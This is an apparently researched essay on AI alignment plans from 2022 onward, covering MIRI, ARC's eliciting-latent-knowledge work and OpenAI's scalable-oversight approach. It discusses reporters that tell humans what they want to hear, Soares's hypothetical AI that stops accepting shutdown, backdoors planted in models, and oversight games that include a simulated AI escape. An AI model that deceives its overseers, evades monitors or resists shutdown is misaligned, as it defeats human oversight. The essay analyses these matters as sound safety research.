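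Two things Shah said in the same interview limit how far this can replace a plan. He made an exception for a model's inclination to misbehave, which he thinks could change significantly from one model to the next because it depends on small details of the later stages of training. That inclination is what a developer most needs to predict before the first critical try. He also thinks progress could become very fast in calendar time if AI systems take over much of the research, although it would stay gradual relative to the resources put into it. A forecast for the next few models might then cover weeks instead of a year.

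On the other hand, Shah has a good example of the danger of settling details too soon. Two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding more alignment research to training data so that models would be better at helping with it. By December 2025 opinion had almost reversed. Researchers preferred to filter such text out, because a model might pick up the persona of a malicious AI from it or learn how its developers intended to catch it. A company that had committed to the earlier idea would have been stuck with a policy its own researchers had come to think was harmful. Shah used the example to argue against firm commitments, but it applies just as well to detailed plans that can't be revised.

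### MIRI's own plan

MIRI admitted in December 2022 that it had no organisational plan for solving alignment, which raises the question of whether it was asking more of others than of itself. In the comments on Bensinger's post, a MIRI staff member answered that a plan is crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, and that MIRI was not one of them. The staff member expected MIRI to put everything into any research direction that came to offer a significant amount of hope.

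Readers of the post disagreed about this excuse. One objected that MIRI did want to build a friendly AI, so its plan seemed relevant, as did what it would do if it thought somebody else was about to build AGI. Another replied that MIRI had published far more about how one might go about it than any of the major institutions building AGI, and that a very small group not trying to build AGI did not need a plan in the same sense.

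MIRI's reason is a good answer to a charge of hypocrisy. People who live below a dam may ask its builders what happens if it cracks, even if they couldn't design a dam themselves. MIRI had also changed course when it judged its own research directions too slow, which is something it asks of others.

It is unclear whether anyone could have met the demand. MIRI had worked on alignment for longer than the companies and cared more about having a plan, and it still had none. Perhaps no one could have written an adequate plan in 2022, or perhaps MIRI was badly placed to write one, as Christiano's opinion of its abilities implies. If no one could, then asking the companies for an adequate plan before they build AGI amounts to asking them to stop. Yudkowsky would accept that, and in 2023 he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. But asking companies to stop is different from asking for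 a document, and Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that persuading everyone not to build powerful AI takes a kind of international cooperation that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much smaller.

### What can fairly be asked

Suppose Christiano is right that most of what people need to know about alignment will come from experiments on systems that don't exist yet. It would then be unfair to ask a company for a finished technical solution, to hold it to the details of one, or to expect an answer now to every difficulty in the third of the six tests. But for each difficulty it can't yet answer, the company can say how it expects to find the answer before the first critical try. If it is counting on weaker systems to reveal deception, it should say which systems, what it expects to see in them, and why the lesson would still apply to a system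 that could win.

Shah's method of forecasting problems a year ahead suggests a way to check whether learning along the way works. A company could publish its forecasts and later report which problems it had foreseen. If serious problems that nobody had forecast kept arriving, that would be evidence against learning along the way, and it would come while there was still time to use it. Forecasting takes little effort compared with the research itself. Neither forecasts nor the branching plan that Bensinger and his colleagues asked for would tie a company to any method. In such a plan, a company could write that it will add alignment research to its training text unless it finds that this makes models worse.

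The decision to delay needs the most advance work. Christiano himself argues that a company can push ahead and build AGI without solving alignment, because no failed product will stop it. If so, the company has to stop itself, and it needs to set the rules for doing so before the evidence comes in, because by then rivals will be close and the executives who must decide will have a lot of money at stake. The hoped-for delay of six months to two years also raises questions that no experiment on AI will answer, such as who would call it, what evidence would be enough, which other companies would have to join in, and what researchers would do with the time. A company could have started to answer these questions in 2022.

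## The research proposals available in mid-2022

When Yudkowsky wrote his list in June 2022, no company trying to build AGI had published a plan for aligning it. The available work consisted of methods for training safer systems and research agendas listing problems that somebody would have to solve first.

Hubinger's 2020 overview covers eleven such methods, most of which combine a way of training a capable model with a way of inspecting it. In one proposal, two models debate in front of a human judge while developers look inside them for signs of deception. In another, known as microscope AI, developers never let the model act and only study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. Hubinger assessed each proposal against his four questions, found open problems throughout, and did not recommend one over the rest.

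John Wentworth's *The Plan* (December 2021) is a research agenda, despite its title. Wentworth wanted first to clear up basic confusions about agents, such as what it means for a physical system to have goals or a model of the world, and then to use the results to build an AI that learns and pursues human values. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time. The second step depended on discoveries he hoped to make in the first, so nobody could check it in 2022.

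The most detailed proposal came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021. *ARC's first technical report* (2021) described the work as part of ARC's plan for solving alignment in the worst case.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts from an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault is full of sensors and machinery that humans can't operate well, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of.

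Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the footage. A sequence that keeps the diamond safe may produce the same footage as one that swaps it for a convincing fake, and nothing in the search favors the first.

The obvious remedy is to add more cameras, perhaps monitoring one another. Christiano and colleagues considered this sensible but unsatisfying, because it might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system and they disliked having to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

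"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favors asking the AI. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, its calculations must somehow reflect the hacking. The paper uses the term latent knowledge for facts that a model uses but that do not appear in its output. It proposes training an extra component, the reporter, to draw on the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter answers no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the camera would be hacked.

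Developers would train the reporter on easy questions, because they have reliable answers only to those. For instance, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot. They would hope that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly also answers hard ones honestly.

To see whether it would, Christiano and colleagues imagine that both the predictor and the humans reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. It can be used to calculate how likely each value of a variable is, given what has been observed. The human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

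Two quite different reporters could come out of the training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It checks which points in space contain the diamond, sees that they are inside a robber's bag, and answers that the diamond is gone.
- The human simulator takes the predicted footage, works out what a person would conclude from it, and gives that as the answer. If the fake is good enough, it answers that the diamond is safe.

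The translator and the simulator give the same answer on every question where people can tell what happened, so the training data cannot distinguish them. But if people mislabel ten scenes out of 1,000, a perfect translator agrees with 990 of the labels and a perfect simulator with all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. This is how rater mistakes, one of the difficulties Yudkowsky describes, would get into the system.

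### A game against their own ideas

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder then says what reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. If the builder can't show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible, the builder needs a new strategy.

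To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question and gives a clearly wrong answer despite knowing that it is wrong. The situation can be unlikely. The researchers insist on the worst case because they fear that a strategy that works for human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to develop another. They also expect to work faster this way, since they can test an idea on a simple imaginary case instead of waiting for an experiment.

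In the second round, the builder changes who supplies the answers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities, and the operator exploits one while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers in training. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred. That reporter fits the labels but will still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

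The builder next proposes using AI assistants to teach the humans that physics. Methods for doing this safely, such as debate and amplification, were speculative, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they work and that the assistants are honest. The breaker replies that training a model to predict something may take much less computation than reaching the point where anyone can explain it. For example, a future model might predict how a protein folds with far less computation than a model that could also explain why it folds that way. ARC wanted a method that needs only a little more computation than training an unsafe model, because otherwise developers who used it would lose to less careful competitors.

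In the last of these rounds, the builder searches directly for the change to the human Bayes net that makes its predictions best. The breaker supposes that the best net has no variable for a diamond or a robber. People could then predict the footage very well but would not know how to work out the diamond's location from those predictions. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, an ontology being the set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world. They consider matching the two ontologies a crucial part of the problem. They conclude that better training data is not enough, and that developers also need a way to make training prefer the translator even when both reporters give the same answers.

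### Where the problem stood

Early in 2022, ARC announced a contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, stated that the problem was unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy ARC's researchers had thought of, they could describe a model that would give plainly bad answers despite having the knowledge to give better ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its ELK contest. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. ARC gave the prizes to proposals that overcame every counterexample it had listed so far, then described a new counterexample to each main family of proposals.

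| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward the reporter when its answers vary with the predictor's internal state, even if the footage is the same | The reporter treats that state as a source of random numbers and varies its answers at random |
| Reward answers that help a second AI do some task | The reporter hides a code for the second AI in its phrasing, or in answers that people can't check |
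| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state has changed only a little | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change to the state and a large change in the world |
| Penalise the reporter for using many parts of the predictor | Fewer parts may be enough to work out what people will believe than to work out the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor may switch to a new way of predicting, for which simulating humans is simpler than translating |

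The third proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. In the example, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond, and does it faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, whereas the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty therefore seems to fall on the human simulator, as intended. The idea was good, but nobody could define a small change in the world using only the internals of an arbitrary predictor.

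The counterexample in the last row also matters outside the vault example. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers hope to make a model honest early, while it is simple, and expect it to stay honest because each training step changes it only slightly. This hope may still hold in practice, but the counterexample shows that it depends on new ways of thinking entering the model gradually, which nobody could guarantee.

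ARC was surprised by how many good submissions it got, and by how much they converged on ideas its own staff had already considered. The convergence suggests that the easily found ideas were running out, which is mildly bad news. Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard, and the contest brought them closer to the second.

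Even a solution would not have counted as a plan under the six tests. An honest reporter would help developers reject dangerous actions, and the report is unusually clear about its aim and assumptions. But it does not specify who would use the reporter, or how they would stop developers who did not use it.

By July 2022 ARC was trying to build algorithms for eliciting latent knowledge out of what it called heuristic arguments, explanations of a model's behaviour that need not be as strict as a mathematical proof. An October 2024 overview of its research still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the problems it hoped this work would solve. Others took up more practical versions of the problem. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies openly available language models, explains in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that nobody has a surefire way to find out what a trained model believes, and that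 most people simply ask it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it, then compared methods of eliciting it. Some methods worked well, but the researchers could check the answers because they had planted the secret themselves, whereas the owner of the vault cannot check. The worst-case problem of 2021 was still open then and appears to have remained open in 2026.

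### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, argued in two essays in the summer of 2022 that nearly everybody was working on the wrong problems. The first, *A central AI alignment problem*, describes what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that a team will at some point build an AI whose abilities carry over to fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but whose good behaviour does not. Its abilities in those fields would be strong enough for it to threaten the world more or less alone.

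He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games to follow instructions in English, let certain characters switch it off, and leave the landscape of Minecraft intact. The AI also gives excellent answers to moral dilemmas, so the company decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes generally capable. It still uses what it learned about thinking accurately, but it no longer accepts being switched off, because it can now plan and sees that being switched off would stop it from getting whatever it wants.

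He explains the difference by arguing that all sorts of tasks teach the same lessons about how to think, since the same logic underlies them all. Training on almost anything therefore pulls a system towards general competence, which he compares to a well that systems slide into. But a competent system can pursue any goal, and he sees no similar force pulling its goals towards the ones its developers intended. His main evidence is human evolution, which Yudkowsky also uses.

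This differs from saying that alignment is extraordinarily hard, a view that Soares says people wrongly attribute to him. He thinks alignment is about as hard as mastering other scientific fields, with the complication that people must understand general intelligence before they have much experience with it. He was pessimistic because so few people were trying.

He also concedes part of the objection that nothing could prove him wrong. He says a language model's good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, he argues, but that doesn't make a cleverer chimpanzee any more likely to give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes. A real technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Watching AI pass certain thresholds of ability with no sharp turn perhaps could too, though he could only hope to recognise those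 thresholds when he saw them. He expects most sceptics to remain sceptical until it is too late, and calls this property of his theory inconvenient. It also weakens his case, because a theory that predicts little before the disaster can't gain much support by then.

### Soares's verdicts

The second essay, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), assesses each of the field's proposals by whether it would help with the sharp left turn. Most of it is imagined conversations with other researchers. Soares warns that he probably misrepresents some of them, and he had shown only a few of the conversations to the people they portray.

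He thought ELK failed for two reasons. Developers would train the reporter alongside the AI, but the AI might gain its most dangerous abilities outside that training, as humans gained most of their technology through culture while their genes hardly changed. The AI's concepts might also become unreadable. He compared this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution with tools that work well on vision and hunger but might fail when one species invents abstract mathematics. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and developers would then have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

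Soares dealt more briefly with AI services, Eric Drexler's idea of dividing the work among many narrow systems, none of which pursues long-term goals. He expected the narrow systems either to be too weak to matter or to include one general enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. He described the proposal as an attempt to avoid the hard problem instead of solving it.

He warmly supported interpretability research but thought it unlikely to solve the problem alone. For that, the tools would have to work on difficult concepts in an AGI that had already taken the turn, the AGI's design would have to be easy to aim at a chosen goal, and the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding to aim it. He doubted all three, but he still wanted more of this research because partial success would help whatever other plan came along.

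Soares liked Wentworth's work on natural abstractions most, although he expected it to fail. Wentworth suspected that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so a good theory of concepts would let people recognise an alien mind's concepts. Soares didn't believe this hypothesis, but if it were true and the research succeeded, people could identify what an AGI is thinking about even after its way of thinking had changed, which he considered the first step towards directing it.

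He associated political solutions with the researcher Andrew Critch. He wrote that the chance of getting the AGI companies to cooperate had passed in about late 2015, that even an alliance would need leaders who could tell good plans from bad ones, and that building an unaligned AGI gets cheaper every year. He still encouraged people to try, and agreed that good enough global coordination would be a way to win.

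He counted about three approaches, all with MIRI's support, that addressed part of the hard problem, and one or two others that might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. Two more might add a little safety if somebody else solved the hard problem. At least nine, including ELK, either assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. He expected humanity to fail because of a "problem not assailed".

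### The replies

Christiano replied at length in the comments, mostly about ELK. He mainly objected that Soares's criticisms were too vague to test. Researchers at ARC regularly write down specific ways an AI's abilities might reach far beyond its training, such as a causal model of the world that stays accurate in new situations, or long chains of logical deduction. They then ask whether a given alignment method would carry over along with those abilities. Christiano wanted Soares to describe a computation on which the reporter would fail, but found none in the essay.

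He had himself considered ways an AI might gain abilities other than through training. It might search internally for good strategies, reason about how to think better, or run new algorithms that bring new risks, and patterns of thought might compete inside it as if by natural selection. He thought some of these were real problems, but none seemed fatal to him. He also thought Soares had misunderstood the reporter by treating it as a second AI that decodes the first. Training changes a model in small steps, and ARC's question is how to find a good reporter after one step, given a good one before it.

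Wentworth sided with Soares. He accused Christiano of assuming that stating the problem precisely was not the hard part. If researchers see similar obstacles in plan after plan, he argued, they should take those obstacles seriously before anyone can define them, just as people can judge an updated vaccine promising before the results of the last clinical trial are in. Christiano replied that he was asking for examples, which do not require a formal definition. He did not think the sharp left turn summed up a pattern of failures, because existing strategies failed earlier, for reasons people could already describe.

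Christiano has the stronger argument about method. ARC had shown that someone can give a precise reason for expecting a plan to fail, even with imaginary systems and no experiments, while Soares offered an analogy with evolution and a metaphor about wells. But Wentworth is right that a vague worry may still be correct, and that people who work only on problems they can already describe may miss the one behind it.

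Other readers complained that Soares had judged proposals by a purpose they never had. One of the ELK researchers said the team did not expect to be able to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, since the AI might not know. The researcher added that ELK was meant to help specify what developers want, which is a different part of the problem from the sharp left turn. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work on truthful AI heads the list, replied that it had never aimed at the hard part either. He said he could not yet see the hard part clearly, and that attacking it too early might produce work that missed the point. Wentworth wrote that even the praise was wrong about what he spent his time on. Another commenter said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases when the researchers' own words were available.

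The remaining disagreement was about whether the sharp left turn would happen. Shah agreed that the plans he favoured hardly dealt with it, but he thought it unlikely and was working on the situations he did expect. Richard Ngo, whom Soares had put in the same imaginary conversation as Shah, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Soares needs less agreement than he seems to want, because if Ngo is right, there is a one-in-five chance that most of the field is working on the wrong thing, and three or four small research efforts are not much protection against that.

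The argument went on for years. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) reviews it, including the opposing case that alignment might generalise farther than capabilities. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous future AI systems will be and how much people will supervise them. He was mostly pessimistic himself.

### How far people inside the field agreed

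Soares had a clear interest in concluding that only MIRI-supported work and a few other projects were on target. The eight members of DeepMind's alignment team who reviewed *AGI Ruin* that August had no such interest, although they might be expected to think well of their own field. They disagreed with one another about several claims that Soares's argument depends on, including whether capabilities go further than alignment once they begin to generalise. One thought the sharp left turn was not very likely.

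They were also divided over whether the field was working on the right things. Item 38 of Yudkowsky's list describes AI safety research as unproductive on the lethal problems, because people get rewarded for work where success is easier. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists it among the most controversial items. Two members said they couldn't evaluate it because the answer depends on who counts as part of the field. Another item, that a core alignment researcher must be able to write such a list unaided, irritated one respondent, who said they had often written down the arguments they agreed with.

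One respondent rejected item 42 because, depending on what Yudkowsky meant by a plan, either one existed or many surviving worlds would have none. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been only about the meaning of "plan". The survey also asked for a single mark on each item, which its organisers regretted because respondents often accepted an argument but rejected its supposed implications for risk. Someone who marked "mostly agree" on an item may have worried very little about it.

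About a year later, the organiser reported that the team was working on basically everything suggested in the exercise, from monitoring models' abilities to interpretability. She had also become somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation, because governments had begun to take the risk seriously. Soares had thought the chance for this was gone. The organiser had hoped that other groups would run the same survey, but none seems to have done so.

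Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* appeared on 29 August 2022. It describes the work of the main groups and a number of individual researchers, and includes opinions on some of them. Larsen and Lifland wrote it because there was no good guide to who was doing what and why, and they expected readers to correct their mistakes. That outsiders had to reconstruct what each group hoped to achieve suggests that most groups had not explained it well. At the end of August the field still had no reliable list of its research, though that research could be valuable without a common plan.

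The impression lasted into 2023, when *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* surveyed the field, starting with ARC, and found very little research that both addressed the core difficulties and included a plan for solving them within five years.

### The three claims in June 2022

The claim that nobody had written down a plan was true of the companies building AGI. Whether it was true of everyone depends on how one counts ARC, which said it had a plan for solving alignment in the worst case. ARC had published details of only one hard problem within that plan, and carefully explained why it could not yet solve it. Hubinger's catalogue and Wentworth's agenda were also public, but Hubinger did not choose a method, and Wentworth's agenda began with scientific discoveries that nobody had made.

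The claim that no written plan survived obvious objections was also true, and the best evidence for it comes from the researchers themselves. ARC could break every strategy it had thought of, and Christiano granted that no plan had a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision. But "giant visible gaping holes" is a poor description of ELK's flaws, because ARC needed several rounds of argument to find them and other researchers spent two months trying to fix them. Soares's further charge, that ELK ignored the main problem, was disputed then and still is.

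The third claim, that organisations did not look for flaws in their own plans, was false of ARC. Its researchers systematically attacked their own ideas, published the results, and paid outsiders to try to do better. Hubinger had also examined each of his eleven proposals for weaknesses. Yudkowsky's complaint is more plausible about the leaders of the AGI companies, but in June 2022 they had published too little about their plans for outsiders to tell whether they were looking for flaws.

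## OpenAI's alignment approach of August 2022

Less than three months after *AGI Ruin*, OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a short blog post by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They did not claim to know how to align AGI. They wrote that nobody knew of a solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to use it to help solve the remaining problems. They thought OpenAI could probably build such a system without any fundamentally new ideas about alignment.

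OpenAI planned to train AI systems on human feedback, train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and finally train AI systems to do alignment research. Human feedback is of little use on work that people can't judge, so they need AI help to judge it. That help must eventually be good enough for people to judge the alignment research that AI systems produce.

### Human feedback

In 2022 OpenAI's main alignment technique was RLHF, and its main evidence for the technique was InstructGPT, a set of models made by further training GPT-3 and similar language models on people's judgements. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model 100 times larger that had been trained only to predict text. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 originally, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or roughly ten people's work for a year.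 In December 2022 Leike wrote that he would already have been amazed by an improvement equal to making the model five times larger.

These results showed that making a language model follow instructions was cheap. OpenAI pointed out that they came from tasks people could judge easily. Even on those tasks, InstructGPT sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, made false statements or carried out harmful requests. Some customers also found it much less creative than the original models, a difference OpenAI had not noticed from public benchmarks. Leike and his colleagues did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI, but they wanted to perfect it because the methods they hoped would scale further all build on it.

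### Checking a program too long to read

Suppose a model has written a program of 200,000 lines, and its developers want to reward it if the program is sound. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need 1,000 hours to give one rating. Recursive reward modelling, which OpenAI chose as its main direction, works up to that rating from smaller tasks:

1. Developers have a model review single functions of a few dozen lines. People can check these reviews themselves by reading the function and running it. Their ratings train a reward model, which predicts the rating a person would give, and reinforcement learning then trains the reviewer to score well with the reward model.
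2. Developers have a model review whole files. People would struggle to rate these longer reviews alone, so the function reviewer points out suspicious lines and they check whether each complaint is justified. Their ratings produce a file reviewer.
3. With the file reviewer's help, people rate reviews of the entire program, including the places where one file depends on another. This produces a program reviewer.
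4. With the program reviewer's help, people rate the 200,000 lines, and these ratings train the model that writes programs. If the reviewer flags fifty passages and each takes fifteen minutes to check, a rating takes twelve and a half hours instead of 1,000.

People check only the passages that the reviewer flagged, so they never look at the bugs it missed. If the function reviewer learned to overlook some kind of bug, the reviewers that people train with its help may overlook it too. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, his December 2022 defence of the plan, Leike says that people should be able to go back down the levels and judge each piece of assistance separately. This would catch only the inherited mistakes that people can recognise at the lower level.

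One of the two related methods OpenAI mentioned was debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue about whether an answer is correct, and a human judge decides which one won. For example, one model might claim that a program is safe while the other looks for a flaw to show the judge. Developers hope that a capable opponent will make a false claim harder to defend than a true one.

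In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, gives them to copies of an AI assistant and combines the results into an answer. Developers train a new assistant to give such answers directly, then use copies of it for harder questions. In this version the new assistant learns by imitation, so, as Leike points out, it does not benefit when judging an answer is easier than producing one. Recursive reward modelling, by contrast, depends on judging being easier.

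By August 2022 OpenAI had trained a model that wrote chapter summaries to help people judge summaries of whole books, and another that found quotes and links to help them check facts. It had also trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries. People who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average than people without them, even in summaries that other people had deliberately made plausible but wrong. This figure does not measure how many flaws they still missed.

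Leike was surprised that a model no better than people helped so much on a task that people did not find hard. He suggested that the raters might not have been very careful, or that even fairly weak models are good at noticing random flaws. The same research measured the gap between the flaws a model could recognise in an answer and those it pointed out when asked. Leike thought this was the best available measure of the problem behind ELK, the difficulty of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. The gap was surprisingly small, but it worried him that it did not shrink as models grew.

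### What later experiments found

OpenAI's evidence came from models that were no smarter than the people judging them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, the Houdini: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

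From these results they estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In such a chain, people use a weak model they trust to oversee a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the escape game. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

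Their formula shows when adding a step to the chain helps. Suppose a game favours neither side, and players on both sides gain equally from being smarter. An overseer 400 points behind the system it inspects wins 9% of the time. Putting a model halfway between the two raises the chance at each step to 24%, but both steps must succeed, so the total falls to 6%. Adding steps doesn't help if the game favours the system under inspection, either. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one step works 50% of the time, two steps work 58% of the time, and four steps work 52% of the time.

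Debate did best because judges improved as they got smarter, while debaters hardly did. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from being smarter, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and smarter models were no better at hiding a working backdoor. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the two debaters oppose each other. Advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and then the win rates would be a poor measure of oversight.

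Experiments with people give some support to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants on scientific and technological discoveries. People who were less sure of their answer gained more from a debate. A single adviser arguing for one answer did not help, and accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Debate also did not help weaker AI models correct their judgments, which matters for any chain in which models take over the judging from people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable, so the question remains open. The same paper notes that critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models, though the models writing the critiques sometimes invent problems.

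According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the encouraging results come from experiments in which the researchers withhold reference material from the judge. OpenAI's approach needs methods that work for a judge who could not understand the material even after reading it, which is a different problem.

### The limitations OpenAI listed

Leike, Schulman and Wu ended their post with five limitations:

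- The approach gives too little weight to robustness and interpretability, and OpenAI was investing too little in both.
- Using AI to help with evaluation could magnify subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.
- Aligning AGI probably involves very different problems from aligning current models, and if progress is abrupt, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful.
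- The hardest parts of alignment may have nothing to do with producing a good training signal, although developers will need one anyway.
- The least capable models that can help with alignment research may already be too dangerous without proper alignment.

The last one threatens the whole approach. If it is true, OpenAI would have to solve alignment before it could safely use the system that was supposed to solve it. OpenAI acknowledged that it would then get little help from its own systems, but did not say what it would do instead.

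Yudkowsky believes that no adequate plan for aligning AGI existed in 2022. Leike answered that an automated researcher could be much narrower than an AGI. It would not need internet access, long-term goals or memory between tasks, and developers could deliberately damage its knowledge of subjects such as biology. He gave the example of a theorem prover, whose proofs a simple program can check no matter how capable the prover is.

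A theorem prover is a good example, but it depends on people to choose the theorems. Leike thought that choosing better problems might greatly speed up alignment research even if no one automated the rest. He also wrote that choosing problems was probably the task he would least like to hand over to models whose alignment was in doubt. The safest assistants may therefore be unable to do some of the most valuable work.

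### Is research easier to check than to do?

The third pillar rests on the claim that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. If so, people can make much faster progress by reviewing the work of AI systems. Leike argued that evaluation is easier than production in many fields. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones that they could never build. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of mathematical problems has solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

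The closest comparison he drew to alignment research was peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about twelve hours on it, yet in an experiment separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree may both be wrong.

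Leike did not claim that the comparison settles the matter. He noted that it is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and that evaluation may be a lot harder when the author is trying to deceive. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick would see nothing wrong with the code. People who are afraid to run a program before reviewing it might find it easier to rewrite it than to look for a hidden flaw.

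He also argued, more generally, that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and each company would have to find its own solution. This is a good reason to hope that evaluation is easier, but not evidence that it is.

John Wentworth objected to the idea before OpenAI published it, when Leike proposed an automated alignment researcher earlier in 2022. In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth wrote that training an AI to produce research that looks promising to reviewers also trains it to fool them. He argued that only a small fraction of the proposals that look good are good, so a search for ones that look good will rarely find a good one. Christiano replied that the argument would apply equally to people's proposals, however good the reviewers were, and that this implication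 seemed obviously wrong to him. Wentworth answered that human authors can trust their own process of thinking as well as the result, and that an AI's explanation of its thinking would be easier to fake.

In the discussion, Leike distinguished two versions of the claim. In the strong version, people can reliably reject every bad alignment proposal by themselves, and RLHF alone would then be enough to train an automated researcher. He thought the strong version was unlikely. In the weaker version, people with AI assistants are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. OpenAI's second pillar depends only on the weaker version.

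Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the principle that checking something is generally easier than producing it. He pointed out that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. One commenter replied that a customer can refuse any program that does not obviously stop. Wentworth thought this would fail against a programmer looking for programs that fool the customer. He added that peer review is easier than writing a paper only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

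The commenter's reply about software was better. It is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw once somebody points it out, so one AI could look for flaws in another's work. OpenAI's critiques helped people in the same way. Another reader objected that fixing every flaw an AI reports does not establish that none are left, and a company about to run a dangerous system needs to know there are none.

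A company can usually tell whether an automated researcher has proved a theorem or made a critique model more accurate, but it will have much more trouble judging an argument that a new system can be trusted. In the earlier discussion, one reader compared this to cryptography. Designing AES, a standard encryption method, perhaps took a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good encryption method, and they still cannot prove that AES is secure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes Wentworth's point without assuming that the AI intends to deceive anyone. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones tend to be those they miss.

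In March 2023 Wentworth argued that the problem lay with the people asking for the research. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Wentworth argued that people who don't understand alignment would be like this client. They would not know what to ask for and might not notice when they failed to get it, so trial and error would not help them. He advised people who hope to hand over alignment research to become better at it themselves first. A reviewer of the essay replied that people can understand many ideas they could not have invented, and can therefore get some value from an expert, but agreed that a reckless company might ask its AI for advice and get a reckless plan back.

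### Replies to MIRI's challenge

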